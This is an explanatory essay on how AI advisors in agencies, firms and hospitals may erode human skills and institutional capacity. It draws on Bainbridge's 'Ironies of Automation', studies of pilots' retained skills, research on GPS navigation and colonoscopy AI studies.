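# Designing AI Advisors That Preserve Human Institutional Capacity

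## What is institutional capacity, and how could good advice weaken it?

Institutional capacity is an organisation's ability to do its work, judge whether the work is good, and correct it when it is not. A tax office has this capacity if its staff can assess a return, recognise a wrong assessment and change the procedure that led to it. Governments, firms and hospitals now take much of their advice from AI systems, which summarise files, draft letters, rank applications and propose diagnoses. On many of these tasks, the advice is at least as good as an experienced employee's. But people who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, and an organisation usually relies on those same people to check the advice. Psychologists and engineers have worried about this since at least the early 1980s, when their concern was automation in chemical plants and aircraft.

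### Where an organisation keeps its abilities

Institutional capacity has three parts: the skills of the present staff, the training of their successors, and the routines and memory that staff share.

Skills are the most visible part of institutional capacity. A caseworker in a benefits agency knows the rules, but also which employers' payslips tend to contain mistakes and which stories about lost documents are plausible. Vladimír Šucha, a former Director General of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argues that a ministry or a court simply is human judgement, accumulated and organised over decades. In his Social Europe essay *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well* (2026), he says much of this judgement is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully state, so nobody can write it down and file it.

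Because staff leave, an organisation also needs a way to train new caseworkers. Most give beginners the simple cases and have someone senior review the results. This gets the simple cases done and also trains the beginners, though budgets don't list it as training. Šucha expects junior posts to disappear first when an organisation adopts AI, because their output is the easiest for AI to match, and these are the posts in which people practise judgement and learn it from others.

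Routines and memory are harder to locate. Levitt and March (1988), in their research review *Organizational Learning*, use "routines" to mean the forms, rules, procedures and conventions through which an organisation works, along with the beliefs that support them. A routine can outlast the people who devised it. An office may still telephone the land registry before it approves a certain kind of claim, long after the fraud that prompted the check has ended and the officer who uncovered it has left. The lesson survives only if someone passes it on, through written rules, word of mouth or apprenticeship. Levitt and March describe how this fails when there are many newcomers or the people who should teach them lack the time. Organisations also retrieve most easily the routines they have used often and recently, and have trouble recovering old, unused skills.

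The same review comments on the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied a specialist's rules to new cases. These programs made looking things up easier and more reliable, but Levitt and March thought they would probably make it harder for the organisation to learn, because they lacked the "casual validity checking" of older ways of finding information. For example, a colleague who is asked for a precedent may also warn that the court has since overturned it.

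Each part depends on the other two, and one can fail while the others still seem healthy. An agency full of experts, with no one being trained to replace them, will do excellent work for some years. A failure can also go unnoticed until the institution stops using the tool it relied on. At least one accounting firm gave up a piece of software and then found that its staff could no longer do the work the software had done.

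### Advice and action

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends, drafts or analyses while a person or body remains responsible for the decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical examples of both advisors and systems that act alone. Software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy is an advisor, because the doctor decides what to do about them. An eye-screening system for people with diabetes, which its developers tested on 900 patients, acts alone, returning a result without a specialist also reading the images. Sánchez also notes that older instruments such as laboratory analysers give the doctor a number to interpret, while an AI advisor provides the interpretation, which was the part of the job that took years to learn.

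There are many possible arrangements between advising and acting alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) grades AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, by the role they leave to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs every action. At each higher level, the user becomes, in turn, a collaborator, who plans and works alongside the agent; a consultant, who supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads; an approver, who signs off only in risky situations; and an observer, who can watch and, if necessary, press an emergency switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scheme and traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

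Skill depends on engagement, the share of a task that a person still works through when an AI could do it alone. Two offices with the same software and legal duties can differ greatly in engagement, so formal responsibility does not determine an office's place on this scale. An official who signs two hundred recommendations in an afternoon is responsible for all of them but has read perhaps a dozen. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the open problems of the approver's role.

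### Five terms

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to an outside aid. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), give the everyday example of setting a phone reminder for an appointment. A manager offloads when she reads an AI's one-page summary of a sixty-page tender instead of the tender itself. Offloading is not necessarily harmful. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), think medical students can benefit from offloading rote tasks because it frees their attention for harder ones, but they worry when students offload clinical reasoning.

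Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A payments clerk shows this bias when she approves an invoice the system has marked valid, even though the delivery note on her desk records only half the goods. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, separates errors of commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert appeared. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on AI note-taking in clinics, cites a study of prescribing software in which clinicians faced with wrong advice dropped a correct first judgement in about 5% of cases.

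The other three terms concern skill itself.

- Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill a person once had. A pensions officer who calculated entitlements by hand for ten years finds, after three years of accepting the system's figures, that she cannot finish a calculation on the day the system is down.
- Never-skilling is the failure of a beginner to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. A junior policy analyst whose every briefing has begun as an AI draft cannot plan one from a blank page.
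- Mis-skilling is learning a machine's errors as if they were correct. A new housing officer gathers from the advisor's drafts that student grants count as income, which the rules deny, and goes on refusing students after the supplier has fixed the software.

"Deskilling" also has an older sociological sense, associated with Harry Braverman's critique of work under capitalism. *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies* applies this sense to Swedish care homes and home care. In this sense, deskilling includes cases where an employer removes a skill from a job while the worker still has it. The worker often loses the skill too, some time after the job changes.

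Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, compare the three kinds of skill failure in medical training. They consider deskilling the most visible, because someone who used to pass an assessment now does worse on it, and the easiest to treat, by restoring the practice. Never-skilling produces no such decline, because the person never had the skill. Mis-skilling worries them most, because it feels like learning to the learner, and a wrong pattern is harder to unlearn than a new one is to learn. The evidence is uneven, and they found no direct demonstration of never-skilling in clinical trainees. They also accept that some never-skilling is harmless, because some skills are no longer needed.

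Automation bias is easy to confuse with a loss of skill, since either can lead to a wrong decision. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) distinguish them by whether the problem persists once the AI is removed, as a loss of skill does and automation bias does not. The main measure of retained skill is therefore unaided performance, or how well a person does the task without the AI. An organisation depends on that performance for its fallback, the human ability to take over when the AI fails, is unavailable or meets a case it cannot handle.

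Macnamara and colleagues also suggest why people may not notice their own skills declining. Someone who has given up the violin knows that they are out of practice, but a surgeon who works with an AI assistant still operates every week, and the operations go well, even though the surgeon no longer does some of the thinking. This argument was theoretical, and in 2024 Macnamara and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

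### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short article about industrial control rooms, is the classic account of how good automation can undermine the people around it. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks human operators are slow and unreliable, and who therefore automates everything possible and leaves them whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators must then watch for abnormal situations and handle them, while the machine does the routine running of the plant.

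An operator who has to take over from a machine needs more skill than routine work demands, because something has probably gone wrong already and the usual actions may not work. Operators used to build that skill through routine work. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does it in a few moves and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time watching a machine may be a novice again. Knowledge also depends on practice. People easily recall what they use often, they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they don't retain classroom teaching without practice.

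People also lose context. Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over without this preparation must make decisions with very little information.

Monitoring a machine is no easier than taking over from it, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Moreover, the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, so the operator has no better standard to check it against and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

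These effects may not show for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant are those who used to run it by hand, and they are, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills". Their successors will not have those skills. Bainbridge made a similar point about computers that only advise. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who can work out the steps alone, and gets no practice in thinking. The last of Bainbridge's ironies is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on human training.

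By this argument, an advisor in a benefits agency would settle the simple claims and leave the officer with the hard ones, such as one from a claimant with two part-time jobs, a foreign pension and a disputed address. The officer used to see forty simple claims for each hard one, and would lose the practice that taught her what a normal file looks like.

Much of Bainbridge's argument rests on what psychologists knew about memory and attention, with a few studies in support, and parts of it don't apply well to office work. A control-room operator may have seconds to act, while a caseworker has days, and Bainbridge granted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. But failures are harder to notice in an office. An autopilot outside its normal range typically disengages and hands control to the pilots, as Macnamara and colleagues note. The pilots can't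 miss this, whereas a wrong recommendation in a benefits file looks just like a right one.

### Ten thousand cases

Reviewers can lose much of their skill with little change in an organisation's accuracy figures. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year with an AI advisor that is right 98% of the time, which leaves 200 wrong recommendations. Reviewers read every case and catch 80% of the errors, so 40 wrong decisions go out. Some years later, their skill has faded and they catch only 40%, so 120 go out. Three times as many people now receive a wrong decision, but the agency's final accuracy has fallen only from 99.6% to 98.8%.

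In general, if the advisor is right in a share *a* of cases and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors without overturning any correct recommendation, final accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*. When *a* is 0.98, reviewers can add at most two percentage points, so if the share of errors they catch falls from 80% to 40%, final accuracy falls only from 99.6% to 98.8%. The decline is harder to see with a better advisor. When *a* is 0.995, the same decline lowers final accuracy from 99.9% to 99.7%.

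Spot checks would not help much. A random audit of 200 decisions would find about one error on average while the reviewers were good, and two or three once they had declined. Roughly three in ten audits of the weaker reviewers would still find one error or none. Šucha similarly complains that institutions in general measure output, which AI reliably keeps up.

The agency makes fewer mistakes while the advisor works well. If its staff working alone would get 95% of cases right, they would make 500 wrong decisions a year, far more than the 120 made with the advisor. Their weakened skill becomes a serious problem when the advisor gets worse, for example because the law has changed and the system has not been updated.

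| | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor right in 98% of cases | 40 wrong decisions (99.6% accurate) | 120 wrong decisions (98.8% accurate) |
| Advisor right in 90% of cases | 200 wrong decisions (98.0% accurate) | 600 wrong decisions (94.0% accurate) |

The difference between good and faded reviewers is 400 people in the bad year, compared with 80 in an ordinary year. An outage would be an even harder test, with 10,000 cases and no recommendations.

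### Assistance, or the way it is designed

Šucha argues that the help itself causes the harm, because whenever an AI does a task for someone, that person does not exercise the ability the task requires. If that is right, a better advisor can only make matters worse. But this seems too strong as a general rule, because much office work exercises no ability worth having. Greengrass separates the effort caused by duplicated information, needless documentation and poor screens, which a designer can remove without reducing anyone's skill, from the effort of weighing evidence and telling one explanation from another, which builds skill. He hypothesizes that how much and what kind of thinking clinicians still do alongside the AI will predict how well they later perform without it. If so, two equally accurate advisors could leave their users with quite different abilities.

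That remains to be tested, though some practitioners think they already see it. One of them, Turner, described to the digital health research publisher JMIR de-skilling where AI replaces mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" where it demands effort, but this impression rests partly on anecdote. The evidence of harm is also limited. Sánchez found that the studies in which relying on AI made doctors perform worse were single studies or had weak designs, and could not show how large or lasting the effect is. So it is still unclear whether assistance itself causes the loss, in which case every organisation that takes good advice loses some skill, or whether the design of the assistance causes it, in which case people could design it differently.

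## Which skills fade when a machine does the routine work?

Airline pilots and drivers handed routine work to machines long before most office staff did, and researchers have tested how both groups perform without them. Pilots retain their manual flying skills fairly well, but they do worse at keeping track of where they are, what comes next and whether an instrument has failed. The evidence on drivers is weaker, though satellite navigation is more like an AI advisor than an autopilot is.

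### Four months without practice

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*, trained two groups of people in an aircraft simulator, gave one group twice as much training as the other, and tested both again after four months. The trainees could still control the simulated aircraft, though some of their scores had slipped by amounts too small to matter in operation. They had forgotten much more of the procedures, the separate steps a pilot must carry out in order.

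An earlier report by the same researchers, summarised in *The Doing*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on how people retain skills, puts the training at five or ten trials and the gap at 120 days. The better-trained group performed better throughout. Emergency procedures were among those that faded most, which is a problem because a fallback consists largely of such procedures.

Other work that Gawron reviews is mostly consistent with this. Sitterley and Berge (1972) had people practise flying a spacecraft from launch to orbit. Their continuous control of the craft declined only moderately over the first three months without practice, but their procedural performance dropped sharply after one month and again at four. People don't always forget procedures quickly, though. Johnson (1978) taught people an industrial painting process with 83 steps and 24 settings, and found no significant loss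 after 70 days. An older review that Gawron quotes concluded that the best predictor of retention was how well a person performed at the end of training, and that people usually regained their old level in less than half the trials they first needed.

These people had stopped practising altogether. An airline pilot flies every week, but beside a machine that does much of the work.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

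In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. In a full simulator at a NASA research centre, each pilot flew into Memphis, where most had never landed. A second pilot sat beside them and carried out tasks on request but offered no advice.

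The researchers then removed the automation in stages. With everything on, an autopilot moved the controls, an autothrottle set the engine power, and a display called the flight director showed which control movements to make. Next, the pilots flew by hand while following the flight director, and then without it, using the basic instruments.

The pilots did this reasonably well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot on, 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 when flying by hand without it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The hardest phase was the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. Pilots failed to hold the assigned speed in 12 of 32 missed approaches under one of the two hand-flown arrangements and in 2 of 32 under the other. Only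 two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so most had kept this skill for years with little practice.

Navigation went much worse. The flight management computer normally stores the route and follows it from point to point. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, noticing when they reached each point and setting up the equipment for the next. All had trained in this but no longer practised it. Fifteen of the sixteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen flew to it without difficulty, but errors were common after that. Four pilots failed to start a descent to a height that they had read from the chart and said aloud. Four did not set the final course to the runway, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three went below the minimum height, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards.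 Only one pilot made none of these errors.

The third test concerned faulty instruments. The researchers disabled the system that warns of such faults. Without telling the pilots, they then made the altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator, and finally blocked the sensors behind every airspeed reading in the cockpit. The pilots still had another working altimeter and heading indicator.

| Pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter lag | Heading error | Unreliable airspeed |
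|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked on a problem | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from height or heading, or neared a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed, but only 69% cross-checked the altimeter and 63% the heading indicator. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the eleven who did, perhaps because they checked too late. With the airspeed fault, fifteen pilots worked out what was wrong, yet half of them set off the stall warning four or more times. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Pilots usually recover by lowering the nose and, often, adding power. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power.

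### Lack of practice or lack of attention?

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally, or something else. They were thinking about something else roughly 20% of the time with full automation, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was .56 (where 1 is a perfect match), so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation between pilots. Its correlation with the number of stall warnings was .76, but it had no significant relationship with hand-flying errors.

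Casner and colleagues infer that cognitive skill fades when pilots stop following what the automation does, and that this matters more than whether the automation is on. None of the sixteen pilots practised beacon navigation, so differences in deliberate practice cannot explain why some did it better than others. But standard procedure requires crews to check the computer's work, for example by making their own rough calculation when it proposes a new point at which to start descending. A pilot who makes that calculation rehearses navigation on every flight, while one who enters the route before departure and then stops paying attention gets no rehearsal from the same number of hours.

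Casner and colleagues' study of sixteen pilots can't prove that automation eroded their skills, because it had no comparison group that had flown without automation and no earlier scores for the pilots it tested. Pilots navigating by beacon into an unfamiliar airport may always have made some of the errors seen in fifteen of the sixteen flights. Mind-wandering was also measured in the same sessions as the errors, and a pilot whose attention drifts during a session will make mistakes in it whether or not any skill has faded over the years. With so few pilots, the true correlation between mind-wandering and navigation errors could plausibly lie anywhere from about .1 to .8.

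The contrast between hand-eye and cognitive skill may also be partly due to differences in practice. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, whereas none practised navigating by beacon. The 1971 experiment avoids this problem because its trainees practised neither skill during the four months. Together the two studies make a better case than either alone, although the losses they found differed somewhat. The 1971 trainees forgot sequences of steps, while Casner's pilots mostly remembered how to work the beacon equipment but lost track of the flight.

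### How safe is hand-flying?

Some evidence about manual control is less reassuring. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, who in 2010 examined how airline pilots' handling related to their recent flying, also found some deterioration, which Casner and colleagues describe as "rustiness" that led to few serious errors. A Flight Safety Foundation article reports that pilots who took a test had not kept as much manual skill as they believed, and that some airlines added simulator sessions in response. Casner and colleagues expect hand-eye skill to last only in pilots who mastered it at the start. The sixteen pilots they studied had done so and were still relying on that early skill, as Bainbridge would describe it.

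Accident records don't settle which skills fade. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) counted 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airliners went out of control. He found that reports on 41 of them cited poor manual skill, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. That category mixes handling with understanding, which the simulator studies separate. Leonidov also models how fast skill decays, using a 30% decline over four months that he credits to Casner's study, but Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once and did not measure a rate of decline.

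The accident people most often cite is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew had not connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and had never recognised the stall. The contributing factors it listed included a lack of training in flying by hand, and in using that procedure, at high altitude. It also criticised the information the crew got from the cockpit displays and warnings.

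At cruising height the autopilot normally does the flying, so crews get little chance to learn to handle the aircraft there. The bureau did not find that these pilots had once had this skill and lost it to the autopilot. Their case is closer to never-skilling (not learning a skill in the first place) than to deskilling (losing one), and practising skills they had already mastered would not have taught them this one.

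### What satellite navigation does to drivers and walkers

Satellite navigation resembles an AI advisor more closely than an autopilot does, because it recommends each turn but leaves the driving or walking to the person. Two claims about its effects need separate evidence. One is that people learn less about a route when they follow GPS. The other is that years of GPS use weaken their general ability to find their way, even in places where they have never used it.

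*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a study in which Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) tested what people learn about a route. Sixty-six people walked to six places in a city, each between 157 and 325 yards away, with three turns on the way. Twenty-two used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and 21 walked each route once with a researcher and then repeated it alone. The GPS users walked further and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and drew poorer sketches of the routes afterwards. The people guided by a researcher did best.

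The phones of 2008 may explain part of this result. The device was unfamiliar, and its small screen often could not show both the walker and the destination. The guided group also had the advantage of having seen each route before.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies. Six of them gave some people GPS and others a different aid or none, then tested their knowledge of the place. The GPS users did worse in two, better on at least one measure in two, and no differently in the other two, one of which was a later experiment by Ishikawa. When Miola and colleagues pooled experiments and surveys, GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of a place (a correlation of −.18). The pooled result for wayfinding was close to zero and very uncertain. Most of the wayfinding experiments tested people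 while the GPS was on, so they measured how useful it was rather than how well people manage without it. Miola and colleagues rated more than two-thirds of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias.

The main evidence of lasting harm is Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and tested them without GPS in virtual mazes. In one maze, twelve paths led out from a central platform into a landscape with mountains and pyramids, and people had to learn which paths held an object. The researchers showed the paths in pairs, then changed the pairings. Someone who had learned that an object lay a little to the right of the pyramids could still find it, but someone who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would often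 go wrong.

Drivers with more GPS experience relied somewhat less on the layout of the landscape, drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks, though the significant correlations were small (−.20 to −.26). About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers returned for retesting. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on some measures, with correlations of −.68 for one maze score and −.52 for map drawing.

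The follow-up had only thirteen participants, and Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned it. They tested 22 correlations between two measures of GPS use and eleven measures of navigation, and seven were significant. The correlation of −.68 used maze scores from the second of two test rounds, while scores from the first round gave a correlation of .05. They argue that GPS use caused the decline, because heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction as poorer and so had no obvious reason to rely on the device. But self-ratings were a weak guide to ability in this study. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated their sense of direction highly learned faster but made more errors in the second test round. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions.

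Causation could also run the other way, from weak memory to GPS use. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) provides weak evidence for this. The study compared how well older drivers remembered where information came from. Those who kept GPS as a backup in case they forgot a route scored 84 on average, while those who used it even for everyday trips to familiar places scored 90, about the same as non-users, at 91. If GPS use weakened this kind of memory, the everyday users should have scored lowest.

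Newer studies have not confirmed a general decline. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, found no link between relying on GPS and navigation performance. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, recorded how much 217 adults in Canada and Australia used Google Maps on their phones over two weeks. Use was unrelated to how people rated their sense of direction or how well they mentally rotated shapes. But two weeks of records reveal little about lifelong habits, and neither measure tests whether people can find their way through a town. One experiment in the review by Miola and colleagues tested wayfinding before and after people used a GPS aid, with the tests three months apart, and found no effect, but the reviewers rated its risk of bias as high.

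The claim about learning a particular route therefore has modest and mixed support, and the claim about general ability has less. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that if people using GPS and people using paper maps cover the same ground equally often but remember it differently, "use it or lose it" is too simple. Instead, a tool's effect would depend on how much of its working the user can see. That would favour improving a tool's design over reducing its assistance. But Ishikawa's later experiment found no difference between GPS and a paper map in how well people judged directions, so the contrast between the two tools is uncertain.

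### From the cockpit to the office

The more reassuring findings about pilots concern hand-eye skill, which an official working with an AI advisor hardly uses. Her work is closer to the pilots' navigation and fault-finding. She must know which steps of a case are complete, compare the advisor's account with the documents, and decide what to do when they conflict. In the altimeter test, all sixteen pilots remarked on the fault, but five never looked at another altimeter. An official may likewise remark that a recommendation looks odd but sign it without checking the documents.

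Forgotten procedures are probably the easiest loss to repair. Offices usually have written procedures, so staff can look up a step that a pilot would need to remember at once. Gawron also describes a spaceflight experiment in which one group rehearsed without flying the simulator and showed no significant loss after four months. If an agency's system fails for a week, staff who once knew the routine steps well may therefore relearn them fairly quickly.

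The ability to recognise that a plausible answer is wrong is harder to maintain. In Casner's study, pilots whose airline training at least sometimes included practice with puzzling instrument readings coped no better with the three faults than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare people for new ones. If so, a yearly exercise in which caseworkers look for the same planted error would mostly teach them to find that error.

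The two claims about GPS have counterparts in office work. A manager who has read only an AI's summary of a tender may know too little about it to defend her decision, but still be able to judge another tender well. Her employer could expose that gap by asking her about the first tender. To find out whether her skill had declined, the employer would have to give her a new tender to judge without AI.

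## Do experienced doctors get worse after working with AI?

Colonoscopy clinics can test how doctors perform without AI fairly easily, by switching the software off for a day and counting the growths the doctors find. A Polish study published in 2025 reported that after clinics started using AI on some days, their experienced doctors found fewer growths on AI-free days than they had before. Norwegian and Japanese researchers found no such decline. The evidence that experienced doctors lose skill therefore comes largely from the Polish study, whose results have several other possible explanations.

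### What the software does during a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and draws it back slowly, watching a screen for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall. Some polyps are adenomas, which can become cancer, so the doctor removes them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the camera's images to a neural network trained to recognize the shape and structure of polyps. The network draws a green box around anything suspicious while the doctor is still looking at it. The doctor then decides whether it is a polyp, and often it isn't.

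Doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single colonoscopy. Some never come into view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. The software can help only with those that appear on the screen. When it is off, doctors have to spot the adenomas themselves as well as steer the camera, so what they find directly measures their unaided performance.

The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. But the rate also depends on who the patients are, and finding one adenoma while missing three counts the same as finding all four.

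Detection usually improves when the software is on. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found a gain of 8.1 percentage points. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US veterans. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. Neither result shows what a hospital's doctors would find with the software off. An editorial published with the veterans' study warned that the software might hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone took it away.

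### Nineteen Polish doctors

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that assigned the software by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

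Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This is a fall of six percentage points, though the data are reasonably compatible with a fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points (the 95% confidence interval). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma, meaning the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one, were about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

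The doctors still found as many advanced adenomas, the growths closest to becoming cancer, as before. They found cancer in 8 of 648 patients, compared with 6 of 795 before, but these numbers are too small to rule out a change. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, points out that cancers and large polyps are much easier to see than small ones. If the doctors became less careful, they probably missed mostly small growths.

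Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to alerts become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. But they had no eye-tracking data from the Polish centres and did not know how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

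### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison centre that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

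The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which could have lowered detection, because the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. The adjustment for age used just these two groups, so it could not correct for differences within them. For 37% of patients, nobody had recorded the reason for the colonoscopy. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection.

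When the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That was more than on AI-free days but less than before the software arrived, though the difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or busier days and different patients may have lowered detection whether the software was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues conclude from these figures that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, their unaided results will be a poor baseline for judging the software. Trials that compare colonoscopies with and without AI in the same period would then exaggerate its benefit.

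The size of the fall also varied widely between centres.

| Centre | Before AI | Afterwards, on AI-free days | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Siddique takes this to mean that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. But each centre had only about 200 colonoscopies in the first period, so some of the high rates were probably partly luck, which would not have lasted with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Luck doesn't explain the overall fall, though, unless it raised the combined rate of all four centres.

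Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The analysis included 734 colonoscopies with AI, about 39 per doctor, but left out others the doctors did. Osmani wondered whether the doctors had only changed their habits. A doctor used to waiting for the green box might search less actively when no box will appear, and could probably correct this quickly.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as the institution preserves the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data show no gain elsewhere that would make up for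 the missed adenomas. In a published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating".

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

Mori also co-wrote a Norwegian study that found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Every doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

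Pedersen and colleagues measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than the adenoma detection rate. The doctor judged the polyp's size by eye against an instrument. Norway's quality register already records this figure, and it requires no laboratory result, but doctors differ considerably in how they estimate size.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
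|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting rate, once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, so a modest gain or loss could have gone unnoticed. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed at any stage. Three of them did worse after AI than before, and three did better.

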